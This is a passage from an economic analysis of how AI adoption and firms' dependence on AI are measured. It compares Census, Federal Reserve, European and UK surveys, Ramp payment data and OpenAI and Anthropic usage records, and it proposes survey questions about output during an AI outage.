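| Number of firms | 1,000 | 10 | 1,010 |
| Employees per firm | 10 | 1,000 | |
| Total employees | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Firms that say yes | 150 | 8 | 158 |
| Employees at those firms | 1,500 | 8,000 | 9,500 |

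If every firm counts equally, the adoption rate is 158 ÷ 1,010, or 15.6%. If firms are weighted by number of employees, the same answers give 9,500 ÷ 20,000, or 47.5%. Neither figure is the share of workers who use AI, which would be 9.5% if a fifth of the staff used it at each firm that said yes.

The two rates also respond to different changes in adoption. Suppose the last two large firms without AI adopt it. The firm rate rises only from 15.6% to 15.8%, but the employment-weighted rate rises to 57.5%. If 100 more small firms adopt it instead, the firm rate rises to 25.5% and the employment-weighted rate to only 52.5%. The employment-weighted rate is closer to what a forecaster of economic effects needs, but it depends on so few respondents that one wrong answer from a large firm would move it by five points in this example.

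The real US economy is nearly as lopsided. By Allen's figures, 95% of firms have fewer than 50 employees, and together they employ 26.6% of workers. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of the total and employ 56.2% of workers.

### Why weighting isn't enough

Weighting by employment accounts for about 14 of the 60 percentage points between 18% and 78%, leaving 46 to be explained by other differences. Allen therefore seems to give weighting too much credit for this gap when he suggests that differences in sampling and in the unit of analysis are the biggest reason the surveys disagree. *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, an AI-assisted news article in The Culled Criterion about a Census working paper, gives an employment-weighted rate of 32% for the same BTOS answers that yield 18% of firms. As a rough check, applying Willison's rates for October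 2026 to the employment shares above gives a similar figure of about 34%, when the average firm rate was 23%.

Even if every firm with 250 or more employees had used AI in late 2025, half of the employees at smaller firms would still have to be at firms that used AI for the total to reach 78% of the labour force. Far fewer than half of the smaller firms in BTOS said they used AI, so the two surveys must disagree about firms of the same size.

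The surveys disagree partly because different people answer them. The Atlanta Fed surveys senior leaders, who may know more about their firm's AI than whoever opens the Census Bureau's email. Allen adds that leaders may also feel pressure to report AI use as proof of efficiency. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) also reports a high figure, 69% of firms, from executives in four countries. The definition of AI matters too. When the Atlanta Fed asked only about large language models, its figure fell from 78% to 54%. Executives at firms with almost a quarter of the labour force were apparently counting other kinds of AI, perhaps older systems for forecasting or detecting fraud, so 54% is the better starting point for a forecast about language models.

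BTOS respondents seem to apply a stricter test than "somebody here used it". If 41% of workers use generative AI for work, there can't be many firms with 250 employees where nobody does. Yet in the autumn of 2026 only 40.7% of firms that large said yes. The person who filled in the form either didn't know what colleagues were doing or thought it too minor to count. At a firm with three employees, the respondent probably knows. A yes therefore tends to mean more from a large firm than from a tiny one, and a forecaster can learn very little from a large firm's no.

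The comparison with workers also gives a rough minimum for AI use that employers didn't report. If 41% of workers used AI and 32% worked at firms that answered yes, then at least 9% of workers used it at an employer that answered no or didn't know. The true share is probably higher, since many people at the firms that answered yes don't use AI themselves. But BTOS leaves out government, so the two surveys don't cover quite the same people. Allen doubts that unreported use still explains much of the disagreement between surveys, given how many executives now report using AI.

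### Europe's longer list

US workers use AI more than European workers do, but for a while US firms appeared to use it less than European firms. The St. Louis Fed economists attribute this discrepancy to the survey questions. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, coordinates a survey of firms with at least ten employees in 32 countries. Firms report whether they use any of eight listed technologies, including speech recognition, image recognition and language generation, for any business purpose. Those that do then indicate the purpose.

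Among EU firms that use AI, 35% use AI for marketing and sales, 31% for organising business processes, 23% for accounting and controlling, and only 21% in production. About 4% of all EU firms use AI in production, which implies that roughly 19% use it for at least one purpose. On average across European countries, the share of firms using AI for at least one purpose is five times the share using it in production.

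The economists applied this relationship to the United States. In early 2025, about 7% of US firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI in producing goods or services. If US firms resembled European ones, about 34% would have been using it for some purpose, roughly the Dutch rate and among the highest in Europe. But when the bureau broadened its question in November 2025, 17% of firms reported using AI. The production rate had reached 10% by then, which would imply 45.4% under the European relationship, so the gap was even larger than the 34% estimate suggests.

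The St. Louis Fed economists think the gap has more to do with Eurostat's list of eight AI options than with its exclusion of firms with fewer than ten employees, since excluding those firms from BTOS as well makes little difference. A manager who has forgotten about the transcription software may remember it on seeing "speech recognition" in the list, whereas BTOS has one general question with a few examples in brackets. The Census Bureau's own AI supplements, which use longer lists, do find higher rates, but how much of the gap this closes is still unknown.

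The factor of five may also be wrong for the United States. Under the two BTOS wordings, the production rate was about three-fifths of the any-purpose rate, compared with about a fifth in Europe. A European firm that uses AI for marketing can tick "marketing" and leave "production" blank. Before November 2025, a US firm had only one box to tick, and some firms probably said yes for uses that European firms would have reported under another purpose. If so, the 7% already included some of the uses the economists were trying to add, and 34% is too high. The 17% could still be too low, for the reasons they give. The best-supported finding is that the old BTOS rate is not evidence that US firms trailed European ones.

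### Longer windows and telephone calls

A survey's time window can matter as much as its list of technologies. The New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) reports that in August 2026, 61% of service firms and 51% of manufacturers in New York and northern New Jersey had used AI in their business processes over the previous six months. The national BTOS figure was 22–23% at the time. The New York Fed's definition was stricter in one respect, because it excluded firms that used AI only to search for information.

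A firm that uses AI once a quarter, for example to draft a report to its owners, will almost certainly say yes when asked about the past six months, but has roughly a 15% chance of saying yes when asked about the past two weeks. If the window explained the whole difference, about a third of all firms would have to have used AI since February but not in the last two weeks, which seems too many. New York's mix of industries probably contributes, because information, business services and finance had the highest rates in the regional survey, and rates in information and finance are also high in BTOS. Payment records give a high figure too. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for AI in September 2026.

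The UK government surveys businesses by telephone instead. For *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026), interviewers spoke to 3,503 businesses between January and April 2026, then interviewed 50 of them again at greater length. An interviewer can explain what counts as AI, which a web form can't, though some managers may not like telling a stranger that they have none. The sample is about a sixth the size of a single BTOS round, so it supports fewer breakdowns by business size and sector. The study is also only roughly annual. When it was published in October, the interviews were six to nine months old, and the BTOS rate had risen by about five points since April.

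Surveys that keep their question consistent show fast growth in AI use, whether the rates they report are high or low. In the New York region, the share of service firms reporting AI use rose from 25% in 2024 to 40% in 2025 and 61% in 2026. Among manufacturers, it rose from 16% to 26% to 51% over the same years.

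## How much do firms that say yes actually use AI?

Most US firms that use AI use it in only a few parts of the business. The most detailed evidence comes from the AI supplement to BTOS, which the Census Bureau ran from November 2025 to February 2026. About 117,000 businesses responded, several times as many as in any other survey below.

### Functions and tasks

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, the bureau's working paper on the supplement, reports that 57% of firms using AI used it in three or fewer of fifteen business functions. The most common were sales and marketing (52% of AI users), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common. Much of this use was therefore in functions where a short outage would do little immediate damage. For example, a furniture maker whose AI marketing tool fails can still build and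 deliver furniture that week.

The 57% partly reflects firm size. Most US employers are small. A plumbing business with four staff has no personnel or research department, so it could use AI in everything it does and still count as a narrow user.

The bureau also asked what workers did with generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or other content. Among firms whose workers used it, 85% said they used it to write or edit, 50% to search for information or technical help, and 47% to analyse documents. About 65% of these firms used it for three or fewer types of task.

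Neither count measures how much a firm depends on AI. The hypothetical software firm in the first section used AI in three functions and would lose 64% of a month's output without it, yet it would be among the 57%.

Of firms using AI, 66% said that it only augmented tasks, meaning that it helped staff do them. Another 25% said that it augmented tasks and also replaced tasks or created new ones. Of the firms that had replaced tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number. About 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced employment.

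A firm can give these answers, which suggest low dependence, and still depend heavily on AI. Suppose three translators start correcting machine drafts instead of translating from scratch, and their agency takes on three times as much work. The agency can truthfully report that AI only augments tasks and has eliminated no jobs. Without AI, its output would fall to a third of its current level, so D is 67%.

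### When workers use AI and the firm doesn't

During the supplement, 18% of firms used AI in a business function, but 23% had workers who used it for tasks. So at least 5% of firms had workers using AI while reporting no use in any function. The share must be higher than that, because *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also reports that some firms used AI in a function but had no workers using it for tasks.

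A hotel might have software that sets room prices automatically, though nobody on staff types a prompt. The manager of the hotel next door might answer guests' reviews with a personal chatbot account, which the owner doesn't count as the hotel's AI. An outage would hurt the first hotel more, but a survey of workers would detect AI use only at the second.

Managers seem to miss much of what their workers do with AI, even when the bureau asks about it directly. In BTOS, firms employing 41% of the workforce said their workers used AI. In the Real-Time Population Survey from late 2025, 41% of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs. Both figures could be right only if every employee at those firms used AI and nobody elsewhere did. BTOS leaves out government, but that is unlikely to explain the conflict.

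### Which kind of use goes with job cuts

The Census researchers also found that firms were more likely to report that AI had reduced employment if they used it in more functions or had made operational investments such as training, new workflows and new technology. Workers' use of AI for their own tasks had no significant link to reported job cuts once the researchers accounted for these two factors.

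This fits the distinction between any use and embedded use. A firm whose employees draft emails with a chatbot still needs those employees, whereas a firm that has rebuilt its claims process around a model may need fewer people to run it.

But these are correlations, and other explanations are plausible. A firm that had already decided to cut staff may have bought AI to help the remaining employees cope. A respondent who follows AI closely may report its use in more functions and also be quicker to credit it for job cuts. The researchers also found that firms with broader AI use performed better commercially, but the direction of causation is again unclear, since a firm that is doing well can afford more AI.

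A forecaster can still use the result to decide where to look for dependence on AI. Whatever caused the cuts, a firm that has put AI into many functions and also lost staff has fewer people who could take over if the AI failed.

### What executives report

Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov and colleagues asked senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia the same questions about their whole firms. They worked with the Atlanta Fed, the Bank of England, the German Bundesbank and Macquarie University. Most respondents were chief executives, chief financial officers or senior finance managers. Respondents reported that 69% of the firms used AI, most often to generate text, followed by creating visual content and processing data with machine learning.

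More than two-thirds of the executives used AI themselves in a typical week. Average use was 1.5 hours, or under 4% of a 40-hour week. But an executive's own hours are a poor guide to how heavily the firm uses AI. A finance chief who spends an hour a week with a chatbot may run a department where AI software matches every invoice to its order.

More than 90% of executives reported that AI had had no impact on employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89% reported none on sales per employee. Shallow use is only one possible explanation for the lack of a productivity effect. The employment result is more informative about dependence. If AI hasn't reduced headcount, many of the people who did the work before are probably still there and could take it back. R, the share of affected output that a firm could keep producing during an outage, was therefore probably high at most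 of these firms in early 2026. It could fall later without any job cuts, as those people leave or get out of practice.

The same executives expected larger effects over the next three years. On average, they predicted AI would raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and cut employment by 0.7%, which would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries. US executives expected a productivity gain of 2.25%. The researchers also surveyed US employees, who expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. Executives decide on hiring, so their prediction probably deserves more weight.

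Seventy-five percent of executives expected their firm to use AI within three years, only six points above current use. Most of the change they predict would therefore have to come from firms that already report using AI, and a forecaster who tracked only the adoption rate would miss it.

Executives' reports may already be changing. In a survey of US firms by the Atlanta and Richmond Feds, published in August 2026, executives reported positive productivity effects. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) still describe adoption among the surveyed firms as "widespread but shallow".

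### Which tasks workers use AI for

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), economists at the St. Louis Fed and two universities, use the same three words to describe what they found by asking workers about individual tasks. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* draws on nearly 14,000 responses to the Real-Time Population Survey between August 2025 and May 2026. Each worker named an occupation and saw its ten most important tasks, taken from a US government database, then ticked the ones they performed and the ones that generative AI regularly helped with.

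At least a fifth of workers used AI in more than 80% of occupations, but more than half used it in only 40% of occupations. Adoption rates for single tasks were lower, with fewer than 3% of tasks above 50%. The highest rate was 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information.

"Shallow" here means that many people doing the same work don't use AI, however heavily the others rely on it. If 40% of workers use AI for a task, they could be asking it an occasional question, or they could no longer be able to do the task alone. In either case, the other 60% are a good sign for resilience because they still do the work without AI, though not necessarily at the same firm.

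The data also allow a rough estimate for the whole economy. Bick and colleagues calculate the productivity gain from AI as

gain = Σ ωₜ × aₜ × gₜ,

where ωₜ is the share of task t in all work, aₜ is the share of workers doing the task who use AI for it, and gₜ is the amount by which AI raises their productivity. Without the last term, the sum gives the share of work that AI regularly helps with. Taking the midpoint of each bar in their chart of task adoption rates gives about 20%.

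If AI makes that fifth of the work 10% more productive, the economy's output rises by 2%. If AI then vanished and everyone returned to their old pace, the economy would lose about 2% of its output. If none of the users could still do these tasks unaided, it would lose about a fifth, before any knock-on effects. The same survey answers are consistent with either loss, because nobody asked the workers what they could still do without AI.

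The 20% figure is uncertain for other reasons. It gives a task that takes ten minutes a week the same weight as one that fills the day, and it counts a task in full even if AI helps with only part of it. It also leaves out AI that workers don't notice.

Predictions of which jobs AI could affect cannot replace data on actual use. These "exposure scores" explained between 5% and 53% of the variation in adoption across occupations, depending on the score. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a column summarising the study, gives the example of medical secretaries and administrative assistants. Their predicted rate of AI use was 61%, but only 16.8% used it. Privacy rules and the consequences of errors probably limit their use.

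Workers who had used generative AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks than newer users did, so use may deepen with experience. Yet average weekly hours among people who used it at work stayed flat from November 2024 to May 2026, while the share of workers using it kept rising. New users, who are probably lighter users, may have pulled the average down while others increased their hours. Weekly hours also exclude the time an agent works on its own, so a programmer who spends two minutes instructing an agent that then works all afternoon adds only two minutes to the total.

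### How often, and for how much of the job

In August 2026, 53% of US employees polled by Gallup said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% every day (Gallup, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Fewer than a third of users therefore used it daily. In February the figures had been 50%, 28% and 13% (Kemp, *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, 2026). Any use and daily use each rose by three percentage points, which is growth of 6% in any use and 23% in daily use. Daily use was highest in technology, at 44%, and was between 8% and 17% in seven of the ten industries Gallup covers.

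Gallup reports that 49% of employees said their organisation had integrated AI to improve its practices. Its page also mistakenly presents this number as the share of US organisations that have begun integrating AI. The share of organisations is probably much lower.

How often people use AI doesn't show how much they use it for, since a daily user may ask one question each morning. YouGov's *One in three workers in Britain say they are using AI* gets closer to measuring depth by reporting how much of their job people do with it. Among the 32% of British workers who used AI, 60% said they used it for "very little" of their work and only 6% for all or most of it. *Digital and AI adoption among UK SMEs*, from Enterprise Nation, which offers small British firms digital tools and advice, grades firms in a similar way. It found that 6% had AI built into daily work across the business, 15% used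 it regularly for specific tasks, and 18% used it but not regularly.

| Respondents | Any use | Stricter measure | Stricter measure as a share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| US employees (Gallup) | 53% | 16% use AI daily | 30% |
| British workers (YouGov) | 32% | 2% use it for all or most of their work | 6% |
| Small UK firms (Enterprise Nation) | 39% | 6% have built it into daily work | 15% |

In all three surveys, most people or firms that say yes fail the stricter test. The share that fails depends on the test, so a forecaster should not apply the ratio from one survey to another survey's adoption rate.

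### Britain's depth questions

In a telephone survey in early 2026, the UK's Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade asked firms what percentage of their staff use AI, how often the business uses it, how much they spend on it and how important the tools are. Most surveys cover depth of use in less detail.

The first three measures can be misleading. The bank in the first section would report few users and low spending, even though its payments stop when one small model stops working.

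How important firms consider AI is a closer measure of their dependence on it than whether they use it. Ingham (2026), in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*, reports that only 14% of businesses considered AI tools of high or critical importance to their operations. Ingham doesn't specify whether this is 14% of all businesses or of those using AI. Since 32% of businesses use AI, the first reading would mean that almost half of users consider it this important, and the second that fewer than 5% of all businesses do. Either way, the rating is an imperfect measure of dependence, because a manager may call a tool critical because the firm would close without it or just because the chief executive likes it.

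### What respondents can't know

Respondents are least likely to report AI that is built into software they bought for another purpose. For this reason, Bick and colleagues treat their adoption rates as a lower bound. They give automatic writing suggestions as an example of AI use that workers may not notice. AI at a supplier is even harder to notice. A shop that outsources its payroll can't easily find out whether the payroll company could run the payroll without AI.

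This error matters more for measuring dependence than for measuring adoption. People are less likely to notice a model that runs in the background of a routine process than a chatbot they have to open and type into. But an outage of that background model could stop work without anyone knowing how to restart it.

Respondents also struggle to say what would happen without AI, because few firms have tried going without it. A manager who remembers how the team worked in 2023 may underestimate the disruption, overlooking that half of its members have since left. An enthusiastic user may overestimate it, forgetting how quickly people find workarounds.

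### Three better questions

A survey could get closer to dependence by asking about one process and recent events, instead of the whole firm and AI in general:

1. Think of the process that brings in most of your revenue. Of the last 100 orders, cases or jobs, how many went through a step performed by AI, including AI inside software or services you buy?
2. When did your staff last do that work for a full day without AI, and what share of the normal output did they manage?
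3. If all AI services stopped tomorrow, what share of your normal output would you deliver on the first day, and over the first 30 days?

The first question estimates S, the share of output that passes through AI, though only for one process. The second gives evidence on the fallback, and respondents can answer it from memory instead of guessing. An answer of "never" or "before 2025" is informative even if the respondent can't supply the percentage. The third asks for D(1 day) and D(30 days) directly. It is the least reliable of the three, but its answers can be checked against the others. If a respondent reports that AI is used on ten orders in a hundred but expects an outage to halve the firm's output, either the outage would hold up other work or the respondent has misunderstood a question.

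The retailer and the software firm from the first section both answer yes to the current BTOS question. On the third question here, the retailer would answer about 96% and 99%, and the software firm 90% and 36%.

The person who runs the process should answer the questions. A list of common software products that contain AI would help with the first question, as Eurostat's list of technologies seems to do in Europe. The bureau could test all this on half of one BTOS panel. If about one in ten businesses responded, it would get about 10,000 answers, including at least 1,800 from firms that use AI. That would be enough to estimate a percentage of AI-using firms to within about two points, before allowing for weighting.

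## What do payments and usage records show?

Payment records and usage logs don't depend on anyone's memory or on how a respondent interprets a question. Payment records, for example, show whether a firm paid an AI company in a given month. But each set of records covers only one company's customers, and that company usually has a commercial interest in the findings.

### How Ramp turns receipts into an adoption rate

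Ramp handles corporate cards and bill payments for more than 85,000 US businesses. Its software reads the receipts and invoices they upload and identifies AI products from the merchant's name and the line items. Ramp counts a business as an adopter in any month it pays for an AI product or service, even a single $20 subscription. In September 2026, 55.9% of the businesses were adopters, up 12.1 percentage points from a year earlier. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, by Ramp's lead economist (Kharazian, 2026), reports 56.8% for October.

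The index covers only businesses that use Ramp. When it launched the index, Ramp (2025) called it "a fair criticism" that its customers are likelier than other firms to adopt AI. Industry mix can't be the whole reason the index is so far above the Census Bureau's rate. Even in accommodation and food, the lowest of the seven sectors Ramp lists, 33.0% of businesses paid for AI, compared with about 25% of all US firms in BTOS. Ramp's customers are probably unusual for their sector, and BTOS respondents probably also overlook some of what their firms pay for.

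The index also misses employees' personal accounts and, as the St. Louis Fed points out, free tools and AI features inside other software. Ramp found that only 4.3% of businesses paid Google for AI in December 2025, but warned that this was probably an undercount because Google includes its Gemini assistant in many of its office subscriptions. The 55.9% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit for US firms as a whole.

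The trend in Ramp's index is more useful than its level, though the sample has also changed. The index covered about 30,000 businesses in 2025, so most of those it covers now joined later. If the newer businesses are more ordinary than the early customers, the index understates growth.

### What a subscription proves

A payment doesn't prove use, and the lack of one doesn't prove non-use, but what firms do after the first payment is more informative.

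Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* reports that about 4% of businesses cancelled their OpenAI or Anthropic subscriptions or contracts each month in early 2026. At that rate, if every customer were equally likely to cancel, 61% (0.96¹²) would still be paying after a year. Some of those firms may not depend on the product and may only have forgotten that their subscription renews automatically, whereas a firm that cancels has decided it can do without the product.

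Even a cancelled subscription doesn't necessarily mean that a company depends less on AI. Kharazian told The Information (*Sequoia Capital Goes All Out on AI Under New Leaders*) that more companies were cancelling chatbot subscriptions while spending on models through APIs kept rising. For example, a company might replace 50 chatbot seats with a model inside its order system, which would make it more dependent on AI.

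Payments are better evidence about one kind of fallback, a second supplier. In January 2026, about 79% of Anthropic's customers on Ramp also paid OpenAI, and 16% of all businesses paid both. In Kharazian's October figures, 44.8% of businesses paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, but only 56.8% paid any AI company, so at least 44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8 = 28.6% paid both. That is half of all the businesses that paid for AI. Ramp improved its tracking of both companies between January and October, which may account for some of the increase from 16%.

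Losing one provider should disrupt these firms less than losing all AI, but how much less depends on how they use each provider. Ramp suggests that engineers may prefer one model and the sales team another. In that case, the sales team's account would be a poor substitute for the engineers' agent until someone connected it to the code.

### Spending per employee

In mid-2026 Ramp began to publish AI spending per employee. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* justifies this by saying that the share of businesses using AI is "rapidly approaching 100%". That is an exaggeration, since 43% of its customers still paid no AI company in October. But spending per employee is a much better guide to how intensively businesses use AI.

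| Monthly AI spending per employee, firms that pay for AI | First release | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median firm | $11.38 | $15.70 | $16.32 |
| Top 10% (median within the group) | $611 | $813 | $801 |
| Top 1% (median within the group) | $7,449 | $9,568 | about $10,200 |

The typical top-1% firm spends about 600 times as much per employee as the median firm. Kharazian describes the top 1% as largely venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. He calculates that 1% of businesses account for 80% of the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic receive from Ramp's customers.

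Very high spending per employee doesn't necessarily mean that employees use AI heavily. Ramp's definition includes API tokens and rented graphics processors, as TechInformed notes. A start-up with ten staff that sells an AI tutor and pays $100,000 a month to answer its customers' questions would spend $10,000 a month per employee, even if the staff never opened a chatbot themselves. The start-up would depend on AI completely, because its product is a model, but it would differ from an established firm that has rebuilt its work around agents.

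Spending by department helps separate such cases. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Customer support accounted for 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June. Support spending probably goes mostly to bots that answer customers directly, whose outages are visible within minutes. But the series is new, and a few large deployments could have produced much of the jump.

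The latest month's figure for the top 1% is too provisional to use in forecasts. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reported that this group spent $7,205 per employee in August, down 9.7% from July. Ramp's index page now lists $8,568 for August, which is higher than the article's July figure. Late transactions apparently turned the decline into an increase.

Spending also understates growth in use when prices fall. In the week ending 23 October, businesses in Ramp's token data spent 8.9% more on tokens than four weeks earlier but used 37.1% more of them. An analyst with only the invoices would have missed three-quarters of the growth in use.

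### A ceiling on average spending

The providers' revenue puts a limit on how much AI the average worker can be using through them. The Chinese news article *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙, 2026) gives third-quarter 2026 revenue of $16.96 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI, with about half of OpenAI's coming from businesses. Anthropic's figure comes from its share prospectus, where a false number would expose the company to legal action. OpenAI's total comes from people familiar with an investor call, so it is less certain.

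Count all of Anthropic's revenue as business revenue, which is too generous, and add half of OpenAI's. The total is about $22 billion for the quarter, or $7.3 billion a month. Now suppose that all of it came from the United States, where roughly 160 million people work:

$7.3 billion ÷ 160 million ≈ $46 per worker per month.

The true US figure must be lower, because both companies sell abroad and many of Anthropic's customers are individuals. The same revenue comes to about $2 for each of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers.

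The $46 per US worker is also an average of very uneven spending. If 1% of businesses account for 80% of the spending, as they do among Ramp's customers, the other 99% account for about $9 of the $46. Even if that 1% employed a fifth of the workforce, the other businesses would spend an average of only about $11 per worker they employ.

Anthropic's revenue is similarly concentrated among large customers. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, reports that about 11,900 customers paid at least $100,000 each in the year to September 2026 and provided 74% of revenue. The five largest provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Some of the largest customers are probably software companies that resell Claude inside their own products. One such company's bill can cover use at thousands of client firms, so use is probably spread across more organisations than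 payment is.

At $10,200 per employee per month, the October figure for Ramp's top 1%, the $7.3 billion monthly ceiling would cover about 720,000 people, or 0.45% of US workers. So spending that much with these two companies can't be typical of the economy. The calculation leaves out Microsoft's and Google's AI products, which many large firms use.

An organisation can spend little on AI and still depend on it heavily. The bank from the first section checks every outgoing payment with a small model. If it makes a million payments a month and each check uses 300 tokens, it needs 300 million tokens a month. At $0.56 per million, the average price for OpenAI and Anthropic models in Ramp's late-October data, that would cost $168, but an outage would stop the bank's payments.

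### OpenAI's frontier and typical firms

AI providers can measure how much customers use the tools they pay for. In *Enterprise signals*, OpenAI ranks its enterprise customers each month by output tokens (the tokens its models generate) per active user. It calls the top 10% "frontier" firms and those between the 45th and 55th percentiles "typical" firms. Frontier firms generated 2.6 times as many output tokens per active user as typical firms in January 2026, and 8.3 times as many by June.

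OpenAI reselects the top 10% every month, so this doesn't show that one fixed group of firms is pulling away. Forecasters also can't use the previous edition, *How frontier firms are pulling ahead*, to extend the series backwards, because it defines frontier firms as those at the 95th percentile and counts tokens per worker. That edition reports a gap of 3.5 times. The number of messages explained only 36% of the gap, and most of the gap came from more tokens per message.

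Agents are the most likely reason for the wider gap. In June, Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other computer work, generated 64% of the output tokens that enterprise customers received from Codex and ChatGPT together. Its share of these customers' tasks could be much smaller, because an agent may write a program, run it, read the errors and rewrite it several times before anyone sees the result. If the average agent task takes 20 times as many output tokens as a chat answer, 64% of tokens corresponds to 8% of tasks. If it takes five times as many, the share is 26%.

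Dividing usage by the number of active users can also put firms in the wrong order. For example, two firms might have 1,000 employees each. At the first, 20 programmers generate a million tokens each per week and nobody else uses AI. At the second, 800 employees generate 200,000 each. The first firm ranks five times higher per active user, but the second uses eight times as much AI per employee. A firm could even move up OpenAI's ranking if its occasional users stopped using AI, because its average per active user would rise.

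OpenAI's figures on plugins come closer to measuring embedded use. A plugin gives an agent instructions for a particular workflow and can connect it to company data, such as a sales team's customer records. Someone at the firm usually has to choose and connect that data, which takes more commitment than typing into a chat window. Each week, 21% of active users at frontier firms used a plugin, compared with 9% at typical firms. However, the figures count a plugin that reads a calendar the same as one that processes orders.

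OpenAI also reports that the number of weekly Codex users in legal departments grew 108-fold from February, compared with fivefold among engineers. Without the starting numbers, this mostly suggests that very few lawyers used Codex in February.

### How total tokens can multiply while the median firm hardly changes

Suppose a provider has 100 customers of equal size.

| | Tokens per firm in January (millions) | Tokens per firm in June (millions) |
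|---|---|---|
| 90 ordinary firms | 10 | 11 |
| 9 heavy users | 50 | 200 |
| 1 extreme user | 500 | 11,000 |
| Total for all 100 firms | 1,850 | 13,790 |
| Median firm | 10 | 11 |

Total use grows by a factor of 7.5 from January to June. The provider can truthfully announce that increase, although the median firm uses only 10% more. The extreme user accounts for 80% of all tokens in June, about the same concentration that Kharazian finds in spending. Without that firm, total use would have doubled.

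Someone estimating demand for data centres needs the total, but it would badly mislead anyone estimating how many firms would lose output in an outage.

Typical firms in OpenAI's data increased their token use by a factor of between 1.9 and 2.8 over the past year, depending on the industry. But token use can rise without firms doing any more work with AI. Newer models often reason at length before they answer, and some providers count that reasoning as tokens. The amount of text in a token can also change. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes a notice that the tokeniser (the component that cuts text into tokens) for Claude 4.7 and later "produces approximately 30% more tokens for the same text". A firm that switched to such a model and changed nothing else would appear to have increased its use by about 30%.

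### ChatGPT at 1,764 organisations

*How Organizations Use AI*, by Chatterji and colleagues, uses OpenAI's internal records, which avoid some of these problems. The researchers followed organisations that adopted ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large workplaces, between January 2024 and March 2026. Three of the five researchers work for OpenAI, and the other two were its paid contractors.

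Total output tokens grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and about fourfold among organisations that had already adopted by June 2025. If total use in June 2025 is 1, it rose by 6, and existing customers account for about 3 of that, so about half of the growth came from deeper use and the rest from new customers. Following the same organisations gives better evidence of growing intensity than comparing changing groups of firms, although a few customers could account for most of the fourfold increase.

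Chatterji and colleagues report that ChatGPT and related non-agentic tools generated the overwhelming majority of tokens during their study period. Three months after that period ended, Codex, an agent, generated 64% of tokens. The two sources may cover somewhat different customers, but so large a shift suggests that findings about chat from early 2026 already describe poorly how heavy users work.

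The researchers examined who was using the product six months after each organisation adopted it, using a smaller sample of 1,764 organisations with usable job titles and 17.4 million messages. At the average organisation, engineers and technical staff made up about 11% of weekly active users, executives 9%, and finance and marketing about 5% each. Many users had missing or unclear job titles. The records also don't show how many people each organisation employs in each role, so these shares can't show whether engineers are more likely to use the product than finance staff.

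Early-career workers sent eight to nine more messages a week than the average active user at the same firm, while executives and managers sent fewer. If juniors who learned a job with AI eventually replace colleagues who learned it without, the firm may have fewer people who can do the work when AI is unavailable.

An automated classifier sorted 8.7 million messages from 973 of the organisations into 60 kinds of task. In a given week, more than half of active users did some documentation or technical writing, and nearly half did technical computer work. Many users also used ChatGPT for legal questions, market research and financial tasks, but these made up a much smaller share of the messages. Most people in these firms seem to use ChatGPT for a mixture of tasks at work, which suggests widespread regular use more than any one process that would stop without it.

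Among listed US companies, larger ones were more likely to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise but used it less per employee. The researchers' estimate implies that a company with ten times as many staff as an otherwise similar one generates only about a fifth as many tokens per employee. Forecasters would therefore greatly overstate total use if they multiplied an employment-weighted adoption rate by the usage per employee seen at small adopters.

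The paper also has limitations. It covers only one product from one provider, so a bank that uses Claude through an API and has no ChatGPT contract counts as a non-adopter. The sample on job roles and tasks excludes organisations that cancelled before the six-month mark, so it overstates use among everyone who signed up. The usage data cover only paying customers. Adopters in the listed-company sample had a median of 2,934 employees, compared with 424 at non-adopters, so their use is a poor guide to use in the rest of the economy.

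### How Anthropic measures delegation

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, uses a language model to assign each conversation to one of five patterns. Two of them count as automation. In a "directive" conversation, the user hands over a task with minimal back-and-forth, such as "translate this document". In a "feedback loop", the user sends the result back for changes. The other three count as augmentation. In these, the user learns something, develops a piece of work with Claude, or asks Claude to check work.

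| Claude.ai conversations | January 2025 | August 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | 41% | 49% | 45% |
| of which directive | 27% | 39% | 32% |
| Augmentation | 56% | 47% | 52% |

These figures, from Anthropic (2026), are for its chat product, Claude.ai, which consumers use as well as firms. Automated use was far more common in API traffic, which comes mostly from businesses. Anthropic put its share there at 77% in its September 2025 report, and reported in January 2026 that it still dominated API traffic in November 2025. However, the newest figures that track the split over time are for Claude.ai. They show that delegation can fall as well as rise. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as memory and file creation, had encouraged people to work with Claude step by step.

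The 77% figure is the share of records classified as delegation, not the share of AI work that businesses delegate, so a one-line classification task counts as much as a long contract review. The classifier also has no information about what happens in the customer's software. If a lawyer revises a clause six times in a drafting tool, and the tool sends Claude a fresh, complete instruction each time, the API records will contain six directive tasks, even though the lawyer and the model worked on the clause together throughout.

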